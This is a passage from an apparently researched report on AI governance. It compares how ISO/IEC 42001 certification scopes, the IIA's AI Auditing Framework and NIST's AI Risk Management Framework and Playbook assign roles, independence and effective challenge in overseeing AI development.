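| Amazon | Parts of AWS's AI operations | Neither is mentioned |

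OpenAI describes the broadest scope and uses the term "AI producer". Schellman says an AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products or services, and gives companies that train models as examples. OpenAI's use of the term therefore suggests that auditors looked at how it develops models as well as how it sells them. But "consumer and business AI products and models" could mean only models that customers can use, which would exclude research models used only inside the company.

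OpenAI's other pages do not help to settle this. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which products each of its audit programs covers but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not this one. The public evidence for the broadest scope of the five is therefore mainly one sentence and a badge with the words "ISO 42001 Certified".

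Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page names two business product families and a consumer app, but not Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models behind them. Microsoft describes the narrowest scope, although its overview is undated and the scope may have grown since it was written.

Anthropic's announcement refers to its AI management system without naming any products. In a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its developer interface, Anthropic lists the certificate and directs readers elsewhere for consumer products. This suggests, but does not establish, that the certificate's scope is commercial. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the certificate in an entry dated 21 October but does not give its scope. Readers can check the scope on the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available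 through its Trust Center. Certifiers must also tell anyone who asks what a client's certificate covers, unless the client has an exceptional reason, such as security, to limit access.

### Why scope decides whose roles the auditors check

The scope of the management system determines which executives the auditors interview and whose decisions they sample, because "top management" means only the heads of the part of the developer that the system covers.

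Suppose a developer certifies only its chat assistant. Its research division trains a new model, and engineers across the company use it to write code for two months before the product division receives it. The auditors check that the heads of the product division approved an AI policy, assigned roles and reviewed the system. They also look for the manager who accepted the assistant's remaining risks. The scope excludes the research director, who decided to train the model and let the engineers use it. It also excludes the chief executive, unless she runs the product division herself.

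On a natural reading, the rule about links to outside services requires the product division to treat the research division's model much as it would a supplier's, and to include that model in its risk assessment. This gives the assistant's customers some protection, but the rule does not require anyone to ask whether anyone approved the two months of internal use, or who did.

If the same developer certified the whole company, including research, the chief executive would be part of top management and the auditors could trace the entire decision to train the model. In both cases the company could truthfully say it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The public descriptions of Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's certificates do not show that auditors examined who decides on the training of frontier models.

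### How much the auditors can conclude about roles and risks

Auditors can check the assignment of roles fairly well. They can ask who is responsible for conformity, find the name and date on a risk approval, and interview the person who signed it. They return every year to check whether the company still does its internal audits and management reviews, so it could not easily let these lapse after the first audit. A certificate is also better evidence than a policy on a website, because stage 2 of the certification audit tests whether the company follows its own procedures.

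Readers of a certificate cannot see which controls the developer left out. The certificate must cite the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, but the certifier does not have to publish that statement. For example, if a developer had excluded the control on reporting concerns, its customers would not know unless the developer showed them the statement.

Auditors have less to go on when they judge risks. NABCB's audit objectives include checking that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment shows to be necessary. An auditor can therefore object if the assessment ignores one of the company's activities or if the controls do not match the risks it describes. But every nonconformity must refer to a specific requirement, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An outside auditor at the hiring-software company described earlier might think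 the release reckless but, like the finance manager, have no nonconformity to record.

Certifiers limit what they promise. EY CertifyPoint stated on a certificate for Google's quality management system, which falls under a different standard, that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance" on the company's performance. It cited the limits of sample-based assessment, which also apply to AI management systems. Under the general rules for certification, a certification audit is also not an audit of legal compliance.

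### The case for certification and the case against

Developers present the certificate as outside confirmation of what they say about themselves. Anthropic described it as independent validation that the company has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Manfra, who headed risk and compliance at Google Cloud, argued that customers could rely on a certified management system in their own compliance work. Microsoft says something similar but adds that a customer who wants a certificate still has to hire an assessor to evaluate its own controls.

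In an article that Google Cloud published, the security firm Coalfire described the company's AI governance as "mature" after assessing it against ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework. On certification, ISO argues that ISO/IEC 42006 gives certifiers the competence and rigor they need to assess organizations that develop or use AI.

CEPA calls the certificate "AI's first global trust mark" and sees its main value in reassuring corporate customers while governments struggle to agree on rules. It quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, who says standards gave his firm structure for managing AI risks. CEPA also points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. It adds that small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

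Certification is most useful to a business that buys a product the certificate covers. The business learns that someone outside the supplier has checked how the supplier manages that product, which the business could rarely check itself. A government or member of the public worried about the next model learns much less, because the certificate may not cover the people who train that model.

Companies' wording can hide this difference. Certifiers must forbid clients from implying that a certificate covers a product or service rather than a management system. Yet on one web page, Google Cloud describes its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", which many readers will take to mean that the products passed a test. The same page correctly states that the standard does not mandate specific AI controls.

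On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists certification among its risk assessment techniques, as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The page also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models, but does not specify whether the certified management system includes it. If the system includes the policy, stage 2 auditors should check whether Anthropic follows it, which would make the certificate considerably more informative about frontier risks. Otherwise, the auditors could have validated a framework for commercial products without examining the policy.

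## How does the IIA's AI Auditing Framework divide the work?

Under the IIA's AI Auditing Framework, boards oversee AI strategy, managers run AI projects and control their risks, and risk and compliance staff monitor those managers. Internal auditors advise management and give assurance. The framework covers the board and all three lines, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 gives the board no duties and creates no separate second line. But the IIA wrote it for auditors, and no board or manager has to follow it. Letting auditors join the team that monitors AI projects also weakens their assurance, and the IIA expects them to be able to give only limited assurance on AI.

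### From a list of topics to a division of roles

The IIA published the first version in three parts in 2017 and 2018. Part I, *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the subject into six components: governance, data architecture, data quality, measuring performance, the "human factor" (mainly human error and bias) and the "black box factor" (systems whose inner workings are hard to understand). The later parts rearranged these and added cyber resilience, AI competencies and ethics.

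These are audit topics rather than roles. However, Part I lists five activities for internal auditors. They should consider AI when they plan their audits, advise on AI projects from the start, and give assurance on how managers handle the risk of unreliable algorithms and data. They should also ensure that the organization addresses ethical issues, and they can give assurance on how it governs AI.

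Part III added that auditors should "provide assurance over first line of defense controls and second line of defense oversight". The sample procedure beside that objective was to "embrace robotics and other forms of AI" in audits. That procedure does not help an auditor check either line. This fits Schuett's finding that the three lines had no key role in the first version.

In August 2023, the IIA's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* still called the old framework "largely relevant and useful", but the institute had a new one within months. *AI Is Here*, by the accounting firm Weaver, dates the rewrite to 2023, and IIA Netherlands' *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024) announced it on 4 January. The official page for the current edition (IIA, 2024) is dated 13 September 2024. It lists changes including more material on generative AI, ethics and accountability,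 and closer links to enterprise risk management and board oversight. The rewrite also organized the framework by role, which makes it much easier to compare with the three lines model.

The IIA has since supplemented this edition but has not replaced it. The IIA's *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* page still presents it as the institute's framework, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026), dated 25 August, describes a set of support tools as a recent addition. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* page lists four questionnaires. Auditors can use one to assess how the board oversees AI and another to learn how management handles AI risks and controls. A third helps risk managers assess management's handling of AI risk. The board's audit committee can use the fourth to check whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately. This fills a gap in the framework's own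 checklist, which has auditors examine everyone else but includes no step for the board to examine the auditors.

Only IIA members can access the questionnaires. The English text of the framework is also limited to members, according to the Internal Audit Foundation's *Demystifying AI* (2024), but the IIA has made a Portuguese edition public.

### Three domains, written for one reader

The framework has three domains, Governance, Management and Internal Audit, which the IIA matches to the three lines model. Governance covers the governing body, Management covers the first and second lines together, and Internal Audit covers the third line's assurance and its advice to management.

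The Governance and Management domains describe work that auditors don't do themselves, to show them what good practice looks like. Auditors can advise managers to adopt these practices or, when giving assurance, measure the organization against them. This helps where an organization has few AI rules of its own. A company with lax rules can pass an audit under ISO/IEC 42001. The IIA's framework gives an auditor some grounds for calling the rules themselves inadequate, though managers can reply that they never agreed to follow the framework.

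The auditors' role depends on how much experience the organization has with AI. They may mostly give advice at a company that is just starting with AI, while a company with established processes is more likely to ask them to test whether those processes work.

### What the board should oversee

Under the framework, the governing body oversees how well the organization manages AI and whether AI projects achieve their goals in a way that fits the organization's values. It should also make sure the staff responsible for AI have the necessary skills. One of its main concerns should be whether the organization's use of AI causes harm.

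The checklist at the end of the framework gives the board a smaller role. Managers should formally communicate the AI strategy to the board, engage it on goals and the approach to risk, and give it regular updates in clear language. No item requires the board to approve the strategy or set a limit on AI risk. The IIA warns that a large appetite for AI risk may not suit an otherwise cautious organization, but it does not say who should set that appetite.

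The IIA also notes that the board relies heavily on internal auditors to learn how well the organization's controls work. If the auditors can draw only weak conclusions about AI, the board's oversight is weaker too.

### First-line duties: owners, policies, inventory and tests

Most of the framework's practical advice concerns the first line. The organization should name an executive who owns its AI work. It should write a policy on acceptable uses of AI, train all staff in it, and require employees to request approval before they use an AI tool. These requests help managers keep an inventory of AI uses, which should record each use's purpose, tool, users and risks, and who manages and oversees it. The IIA notes that many organizations have no central management of AI, so an auditor may have to ask several departments to find out what AI the organization uses.

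For each project, managers should define the objectives, data needs, legal requirements, main risks and measures of success. They should also plan two kinds of test. The first, done at a set point, checks that the system works as designed and involves both the specialists and the people who will use it. The second continues after launch, because an AI system's results can change with the data it receives.

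Duties should also be separate within a project. Database administrators, for example, manage the data that goes into a system and should not be able to change the algorithms that process it. This separation protects against errors and manipulation, but it is within the first line and does not give anyone the job of challenging the project.

Managers are the first to see problems, so they should monitor their projects and report to senior executives and the board. Their reports should include bad news, such as ethical concerns or leaks of confidential information.

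### Second-line duties: identify, assess and monitor

The second line consists mainly of the enterprise risk management and compliance departments. Ideally, risk managers join the first discussions of every AI project, together with compliance staff, lawyers and internal auditors. The IIA recommends assessing AI risks separately, or at least including AI in the organization's general risk assessment. The assessment should cover the legal, social, financial and environmental risks that AI can create, as well as the technological ones.

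The assessors then estimate each risk's impact and likelihood, which together give the inherent risk, or the risk before any controls. They account for how well the controls work to get the residual risk. The organization can respond by reducing the risk, accepting it, transferring part of it (for example, through insurance), or abandoning the project.

When a system is a black box, risk managers and auditors should record what they do not know about it. In the IIA's example, a supplier will not describe its training data, so staff document this as a possible risk. If biased results then suggest a problem with the data, auditors update the board, and the organization moves to a more open supplier. A company that trains its own models cannot solve the problem by switching suppliers.

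This is a much fuller second line than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but its authority is unclear. If risk managers conclude that the residual risk is still too high, the framework leaves the next step to "the organization". It does not give risk managers the power to delay a project or guarantee them a route to the board. At the hiring-software company described earlier, the head of product could still have gone ahead with the biased release over a risk manager's objection.

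### What the checklist would lead an auditor to ask

The practitioner's guide in the framework is a checklist of about 70 items, each with a space for its status or result. The IIA calls it a "quick-start guide" that auditors should adapt to their organization. The checklist does not specify what evidence is enough, so auditors have to decide that themselves.

Take the bank whose lending desk buys a credit-scoring model. Its auditors could turn some of the items into these questions:

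| Who answers | Question based on the checklist | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Does the board get regular updates on AI that it can understand? | Board papers, and minutes that record directors' questions |
| First line | Which executive is responsible for AI projects? | A role description, and an interview with the executive |
| First line | Are the supplier's duties clear, and does anyone monitor them? | A contract with a right to audit, and an independent report on the supplier's controls |
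| First line | Did the bank test the model before launch, and does it still test it? | A test plan that predates the results, and later comparisons of scores with actual defaults |
| First line | Does each user's access match their job? | A list of users and permissions, checked against current roles |
| Second line | Has the bank assessed the model's risks and ranked them by severity? | A dated risk register with estimates of impact and likelihood |
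| Second line | Does the bank choose a response to each risk and follow it up? | Recorded decisions, with names and deadlines, and proof that staff carried them out |
| Internal audit | Has the bank defined the auditors' role as advice, assurance or both? | The audit function's charter, and the terms of each assignment |

An auditor can answer most of these questions from documents and interviews. The question about testing is the hardest because, although it is easy to confirm that a test report exists, it takes expertise to tell whether the tests would have caught a model that underrates a particular group of borrowers. The checklist asks auditors to verify how staff test a system for bias but doesn't explain how to judge the tests.

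Most items concern whether the organization has a policy, process or plan. None covers who accepted a residual risk, or whether anyone outside the project could have stopped it. An auditor who wanted to know whether the second line provides effective challenge would have to add questions about these points. It would also be good to ask for a case in which a risk manager objected to an AI project, and then trace what happened.

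Under one item in the framework, the organization should ensure that the three lines model is in place and includes AI. The model was therefore already on an auditing checklist when the Society for Corporate Governance objected to treating it as a checklist. Auditors could issue a finding against a manager for lacking the three lines, even if the manager has never heard of them.

### A seat on the AI leadership team

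The IIA suggests that organizations set up an AI leadership team to monitor AI projects. Its members would include managers from AI, IT, information security, legal, finance, risk management and compliance. The IIA says organizations should also consider adding internal audit, because auditors know so much of the business. The IIA's 2025 article *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance* also discusses internal audit's involvement in governance committees as one approach.

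An auditor who joins the team hears about a project before launch, when it is still easy to change, rather than later through interviews. But the team monitors AI projects, which is management's work. If it overlooks a serious flaw, the auditors who later examine the project will be judging a failure of a team they belonged to. They may be slow to criticize a decision they heard about and did not oppose.

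The only safeguard is that the organization should structure the auditors' participation so that it does not compromise their independence, and the framework does not describe such a structure. The 2017 text was more specific. It stated that auditors "should not own, nor be responsible for, the implementation of AI processes", policies or procedures, and Part III also barred them from setting or owning the measures of AI performance. Even these rules do not guarantee independence, since an auditor can influence a decision without owning its implementation.

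A condition that only names the desired result is too weak, but an organization could strengthen it by letting auditors attend the leadership team's meetings without a vote, recording their advice, and having different auditors examine the team's projects. The stricter rule in the IIA's 2020 paper, which calls for an outside reviewer, applies to the leadership team if a seat there counts as managing. It is safer to assume that a seat counts as managing whenever the team approves projects or accepts risks.

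Many organizations have too few auditors to assign different people to advice and assurance. *Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2026), written for the risk software vendor Optro, reports a survey of 213 people in internal audit, 36% of whom worked at organizations with six or fewer full-time auditors. If only one or two of those auditors understand AI, the same person will probably advise on a project and audit it, and the only real remedy is then an outside reviewer.

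Other parts of the framework create similar problems with less warning. The auditors' part of the checklist calls for them to create an inventory of AI uses, although elsewhere the IIA has auditors review management's inventory or help build it. An auditor who compiled the inventory is badly placed to report that it is incomplete. The framework also calls for auditors to work with management on a timetable for reviewing the AI strategy, and to monitor AI training as part of the organization's controls. If auditors are part of a control, someone else has to check whether it works.

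### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IIA's official page states that the framework "emphasizes reasonable assurance". The framework explains that, for internal controls, this means the controls will very probably reduce the risks but are not certain to. It asks auditors to apply the same logic to AI, but predicts that they will probably be able to give only limited assurance because AI is complex and changes rapidly.

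The framework does not define limited assurance. In assurance work generally, "reasonable" and "limited" describe how strong a conclusion the evidence supports. With reasonable assurance, the bank's auditors could report that the controls over the credit-scoring model worked effectively last year. With limited assurance, they would do less work, or have less evidence, and could report only that they found no sign that the controls had failed, which could be true even if the controls failed somewhere the auditors did not look.

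The two passages are therefore compatible if auditors are meant to aim for reasonable assurance but can realistically achieve only limited assurance for now. But a director who reads only the official page would come away too confident, as would a policymaker who reads the IIA's issue brief on AI. In the brief, the IIA asks the US government to require assurance on organizations' AI controls, led by internal auditors, and argues that this would increase consumer confidence. Such a requirement would be much less useful if the auditors could report only that they had noticed nothing wrong.

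The IIA gives four reasons why assurance on AI is difficult:

- AI systems are complex, and their inner workings are often opaque.
- Their capabilities and risks grow quickly.
- Auditors have few tools and no widely adopted methods.
- Auditors have few opportunities for training.

More money and time would help with tools and training, which have both improved since 2024. The IIA has added its questionnaires, and in early 2026 ISACA, an association of IT auditors, updated its general framework for IT audits to deal better with new technologies. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* includes a course on writing prompts and a certificate in using AI to coordinate assurance. Both mainly teach auditors to use AI, and an auditor can learn that without learning how to judge a model's safety tests.

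Better courses will not make AI systems less opaque or slow the pace of change, because both are properties of the technology. Since auditors may never fully understand how a system works inside, the IIA says they should examine what the organization does to keep the input data accurate and how it reviews the output. They already audit ordinary business software this way, and they can hire outside specialists for the technical parts.

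The approach suits the credit-scoring model, because the bank can eventually compare each score with whether the borrower repaid. It gives weaker assurance when nobody can easily check the output, or when the worst failures are rare and have not happened yet. If a system changes quickly, a sound conclusion about the version auditors examined may no longer apply to the version in use by the time they report.

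### Do internal auditors have the skills?

According to ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), boards and audit committees increasingly want to know how internal audit should give assurance on AI. ICAEW argues that most AI risk lies outside algorithms, models and specialist tools, although it describes focusing on these as the instinctive reaction.

In the 2025 survey of 213 respondents in North America and Europe, only 28% were confident that their team could audit AI risks effectively. Chambers also reports that 63% of organizations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. Auditors at those organizations have little to audit against unless they borrow criteria from a document such as the IIA's framework.

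The 28% reflects respondents' ratings of their own teams, not measured skill. The respondents also came from Optro's customer panel, and organizations that pay for audit software may be better equipped than most, so the share among all organizations may be even lower. But few respondents were confident in their teams, even though they had little reason to understate their teams' abilities.

There is less evidence on how many audit functions audit AI than on how many use it. In a survey of 373 North American audit leaders in the last quarter of 2025, the IIA and the software company AuditBoard found that 68% used AI at least occasionally to plan audits, and 58% used it in fieldwork, where auditors gather and test evidence. Most (83%) expected their function's use to grow over the next year. These figures show that auditors are becoming familiar with AI, but not that they examine their organization's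 AI systems.

In the same research project, fewer than 40% of the audit leaders thought their company had the right processes to detect fraud that criminals commit with AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Internal Auditors Say Companies Not Ready for AI-Enabled Fraud* (2026). They were again judging their companies' defenses rather than auditors' ability to assess a model.

Funding is a further constraint. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit between October and December 2025. The share who considered their funding mostly or completely sufficient fell from 53% to 45% in a year, and the share who called it insufficient rose from 22% to 30%. The share reporting a smaller budget rose from 11% to 19%. Budgets held up best in financial services, where the three lines model is most established, with 40% of audit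 functions reporting a larger budget than the year before and only 9% a smaller one.

About three-quarters of audit work in that survey was assurance and one-quarter was advice. Most heads of audit also had other responsibilities, such as fraud investigation or enterprise risk management, which the Internal Audit Foundation warns can raise questions about independence and workload. An audit head with a smaller budget and these extra responsibilities will find it hard to recruit AI specialists, or to pay outsiders for work the audit team cannot do independently.

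The professional standards that the IIA reproduced in 2017 required an audit function to collectively "possess or obtain" the knowledge its work demands, but did not require every auditor to be a technology specialist. A function that cannot judge an AI system should therefore bring in someone who can, or tell the board which parts it has not assessed.

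## What roles do NIST's AI framework and Playbook describe?

Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and people who did not build a system help to assess it. The companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests separate managers for development and testing, and mentions the three lines model as one way to get decisions questioned. Together, the two documents describe more of a second line than ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but less of a third line, because NIST mentions auditors without specifying whom they should be independent of.

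### Outcomes in the framework, actions in the Playbook

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter with the framework's main provisions, divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. Map covers a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks identified under Map, and Manage covers responding to them. For example, when a bank considers buying a credit-scoring model, Govern covers deciding who may approve it, Map covers working out which borrowers a wrong score would hurt, Measure covers testing the scores for errors and bias, and Manage covers fixing, restricting or dropping the model.

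NIST breaks each function into outcomes, which describe a desired result without prescribing how to achieve it. For each outcome, the Playbook suggests actions, questions to answer in documentation, and further reading, such as the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework.

An organization may adopt only some of the framework's outcomes and only parts of the Playbook. It does not have to justify what it leaves out, whereas under ISO/IEC 42001 it would have to justify leaving out a control in Annex A. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses NIST's framework after adopting only a few of the outcomes. The strongest provisions on independence are mostly in the Playbook, so a company could adopt every outcome in the framework without adopting most of those provisions.

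| Provision | Where it appears | Line it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, documented roles for managing AI risk | Framework, Govern 2.1 | Any |
| Separate management of development and testing | Playbook, Govern 2.1 | Second line, if testers report outside development |
| Executive responsibility for risk decisions | Framework, Govern 2.3 | Management, at the head of the first and second lines |
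| Board committees on AI risk | Playbook, Govern 2.3 | Governing body |
| Distinct roles for using and overseeing AI systems | Framework, Govern 3.2 | Mostly first line |
| A critical, safety-first mindset | Framework, Govern 4.1 | None in particular |
| Effective challenge of decisions | Playbook, Govern 4.1 | Mainly second line |
| Assessors who did not build the system | Framework, Measure 1.3 | Second line, or outside the organization |

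### Who manages the testers

Under Govern 2.1, roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk are documented and clear. A company where one engineer builds a model, tests it and approves its release achieves this outcome by documenting that arrangement.

The Playbook goes further than the framework. It lists twelve kinds of position whose roles a policy should define, from boards of directors and senior management to product managers, testers and "AI audit functions". It also suggests policies that separate the management of development from the management of testing, so that testers can correct a system's course independently. NIST describes organizations where testers report through the risk management function or directly to executives. These reporting lines can counter groupthink and the sunk-cost fallacy, and they make the testers' work harder to bypass.

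At the hiring-software company described earlier, the engineers who test the software report to the head of product, who promised a client the release. If a tester reported to the chief executive instead, the chief executive could learn directly from the tester that the software ranks older applicants too low. He might still release it, but he would have to make that decision himself.

A large developer could follow the same suggestion with less effect. Suppose its training team and its testing team have different managers, but both managers report to the head of research. The head of research would then resolve disputes between the teams, and may also be under the most pressure to release. NIST does not specify how high the separation should go. In this arrangement, the two teams would still mostly be a first line with a division of labor. The testers would be in something like a second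 line if they reported through a risk department or directly to the chief executive, as in NIST's examples.

NIST also suggests policies against conflicts of interest and against "market incentives that may hinder AI risk management efforts". This addresses one of the weaknesses Schuett collected from banking, that first-line staff are paid more for profit than for caution. But NIST leaves companies to decide whether to change bonuses, promotions or release targets.

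### Executives decide, and the board is optional

Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. For a frontier developer, this covers the decision to train a model as well as the decision to sell it. The provision also places responsibility higher in the organization than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a product manager accept the residual risk of her own product. The Playbook suggests that management delegate power and resources down the chain of command, so other people may make these decisions, but executives still answer for them under Govern 2.3.

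The board has a smaller role. According to the Playbook, organizations "can establish board committees" for AI risk and connect them to the rest of their risk management. This option is useful, but the framework does not call for it.

The framework and the Playbook are also unclear about who decides how much risk is acceptable. The framework says "governing authorities" can determine policies on risk tolerance, which suggests a board. But in the Playbook's suggested actions, management declares risk tolerances, and elsewhere the Playbook gives this role to "organizational leadership". At a bank, the board would normally decide this.

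How much protection Measure 2.6 gives depends on who sets the organization's risk tolerance. Under this outcome, an organization demonstrates before deployment that a system is safe and that its residual risk does not exceed the tolerance. This is one of the firmest statements in the framework, and an executive who took it seriously would have to hold back a system that failed the test. But if the same executives set the tolerance, they can also raise it when a model they want to release exceeds it. If a board set the tolerance in advance, executives would at least have to explain to the board why it should change.

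### Overseeing a system is different from overseeing management

Govern 3.2 concerns roles in "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for arrangements in which people work with AI systems, sometimes treating a system as a teammate. Organizations should distinguish the people who use a system from those who oversee it. The Playbook's suggestions include training and standards of proficiency for both groups.

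In the bank, a loan officer uses the credit score, while a colleague watches for odd scores and can override them. Both are first line and probably work in the lending department. They catch bad outputs one at a time, but neither is responsible for asking whether the bank should have bought the model.

"Oversight" can refer to both kinds of work, so a company can easily offer one as evidence of the other. A frontier developer might have engineers review everything an AI coding agent writes but have nobody outside the research division who can question the decision to give the agent access to the company's systems. Govern 3.2 helps only with reviewing the agent's work. One of the suggested actions also refers to human oversight of "deployed systems", which fits the bank better than a laboratory with a model in training.

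### Assessors who did not build the system

Measure 1.3, the framework's own provision on independent review, is loosely worded in three places. NIST accepts internal experts as assessors if they were not front-line developers of the system, so an organization can rely entirely on its own staff. The assessors need only be "involved in" regular assessments, which the developers may still lead. The restriction also covers only front-line developers of the system being assessed, so a researcher who trained the company's previous model would qualify to assess the next one.

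Some of this looseness is sensible, because an assessment without the people who built a frontier model could miss a lot. Measure 1.3 lets them take part but also involves someone who did not build the model. A researcher from a neighboring team may also ask better technical questions than a compliance officer would. But she probably works for the same company as the people she is assessing, owns the same stock and has the same friends, and she may soon need their help with her own project.

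Under the second half of the provision, organizations should consult outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This is odder than the first half because, read literally, an organization that accepts more risk needs to consult fewer people, even though its judgment most needs checking.

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's documents have almost opposite gaps. The ISO standard requires objective auditors but lets the team that built a system test it and approve its release. NIST wants someone outside that team involved in the assessment, and in the Playbook it wants the testers to have a different manager. It also suggests that policies set out how often audits happen and that someone evaluate how well risk management works, but it does not suggest that auditors be independent of management as a whole or report to the board. An organization could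 put its AI auditors under its head of engineering without contradicting either NIST document.

### The three lines as one option among several

The Playbook discusses the three lines model under Govern 4.1, which is meant to produce a culture of critical thinking and safety. NIST says that organizations in some industries use "three (or more) 'lines of defense'", in which separate teams are responsible for different aspects of a system's lifecycle, such as development, risk management and auditing. It adds that the traditional version may be impractical for smaller organizations, whose leaders can build a strong risk culture in other ways.

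NIST's recommendation is milder than this description. Its suggested actions include policies that promote "effective challenge" of design and deployment decisions, through mechanisms "such as the three lines of defense, model audits, or red-teaming". In red-teaming, people test a system by attacking it to find its failures. NIST describes these people as outside experts or staff independent of those who work on the system.

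The three mechanisms are not substitutes for each other. A red team can show that a model will help a user break into a computer network, but that finding does not determine whether the company releases the model unless the team has the power to decide or someone else has a duty to act on the finding. The three lines model is meant to address this problem, at least partly, because the second line can object and the third line can tell the board that management ignored the objection. A company that picks only red-teaming from NIST's list gets the evidence but no channel for reporting it to the board.

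Other suggestions in the Playbook partly make up for this. NIST wants legal, compliance and risk staff to take part in design from the start. It also suggests protecting insiders who report serious problems with AI systems, and creating paths for raising concerns along "internal and external chains of accountability". The external path goes further than the guidance on reporting concerns in ISO/IEC 42001, where reports escalate to management.

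The Playbook's provision on retiring old systems also includes a question about the power to stop a system. Organizations can document who receives a concern that an AI no longer meets ethical requirements, and whether that person has authority to "modify, limit, or stop" its use. They can answer that the person has no such authority. Still, an auditor or a director could ask a frontier developer the same question about a model in training, and would learn more from the answer than from most organization charts.

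### Effective challenge and the end of SR 11-7

NIST describes effective challenge as a practice in which experts question important design decisions and have "the authority and stature" to change them. NIST borrowed the idea from banking. The Playbook cites SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's April 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the losses and bad decisions that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model.

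The Playbook still cites the SR 11-7 letter. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance keeps the idea. Its definition covers a model from development through monitoring after launch, and calls for the expertise, independence and standing mentioned earlier. NIST's shorter description leaves out independence, so under that description alone, a head of research with enough expertise and standing could challenge her own team's model. NIST partly corrects for this by suggesting separate management for testers, but an organization may adopt one suggestion without the other.

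The definition also makes NIST's advice to small organizations difficult to apply. NIST presents effective challenge as an example of what they can do when three lines are impractical, but a small staff makes it hard to find an independent expert with influence. A company of 50 may have only one person who knows its model well enough to criticize it, and that person probably built it. Paying an outside reviewer would help with expertise and independence, but the chief executive would have to give the reviewer influence by agreeing in advance to act on serious findings.

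SR 26-2 divides work in a way that is close to the three lines, though it doesn't name them. Developers build and test a model. Validators check whether it performs as expected, generally before its first use. Where internal audit takes part, it evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, rather than repeating the developers' and validators' work. The regulators warn about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, and also state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". A few well-placed skeptics inside a business unit might therefore meet this standard, even though a separate validation department that approves everything would not.

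The guidance gives limited support to effective challenge at AI companies for two reasons. First, it creates no enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although regulators can still act when poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. Second, and more importantly, it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers the bank's credit-scoring model if it is an ordinary statistical model, but would not cover an AI agent that replaced it and read applications and recommended decisions. It also excludes the main products of every frontier developer, and it was not addressed to those developers.

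*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that despite the exclusion, examiners will ask banks what their effective challenge is for generative and agentic AI.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's new name for AI in general. The OCC (2026) says that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and that examiners can look at what a failure would do rather than at how sophisticated the technology is. It places the framework's "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" component under assurance, together with testing and supplier risk. This grouping is convenient for an examiner, but it combines challenge and audit, which the three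 lines model keeps separate. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

The banking idea that NIST borrowed has survived the end of SR 11-7, but regulators have not yet worked out what it requires for the models that frontier developers build. One difficulty is that validation under SR 26-2 includes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank can check a credit model against loan defaults, but a general-purpose model has no single outcome to check. Challengers at a frontier developer therefore have to argue from tests and forecasts, which the model's developers can dispute more easily than default records.

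### The Generative AI Profile and the revision

In July 2024, NIST supplemented the framework with the Generative AI Profile, which brings the framework closer to what frontier developers make. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the Profile can help organizations identify risks unique to generative AI, and it proposes actions that fit their goals and priorities. Because each organization still picks the actions that suit it, the Profile does not require a developer to create a role or to separate one role from another. Researchers have also adapted the framework to frontier models.

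NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. No public draft appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 provisions remain current. The known instructions for the revision barely concern roles. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

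That edit directly affects one role provision, Govern 3.2 on human oversight, because it sits under a heading about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST will presumably have to rewrite the heading, and could keep the provision where it is, move it or drop it. The instruction does not require dropping it, because the provision's text does not mention diversity. The provisions on documented roles, executive responsibility, safety culture and outside assessors do not mention the listed subjects either, though NIST may change them for other reasons.

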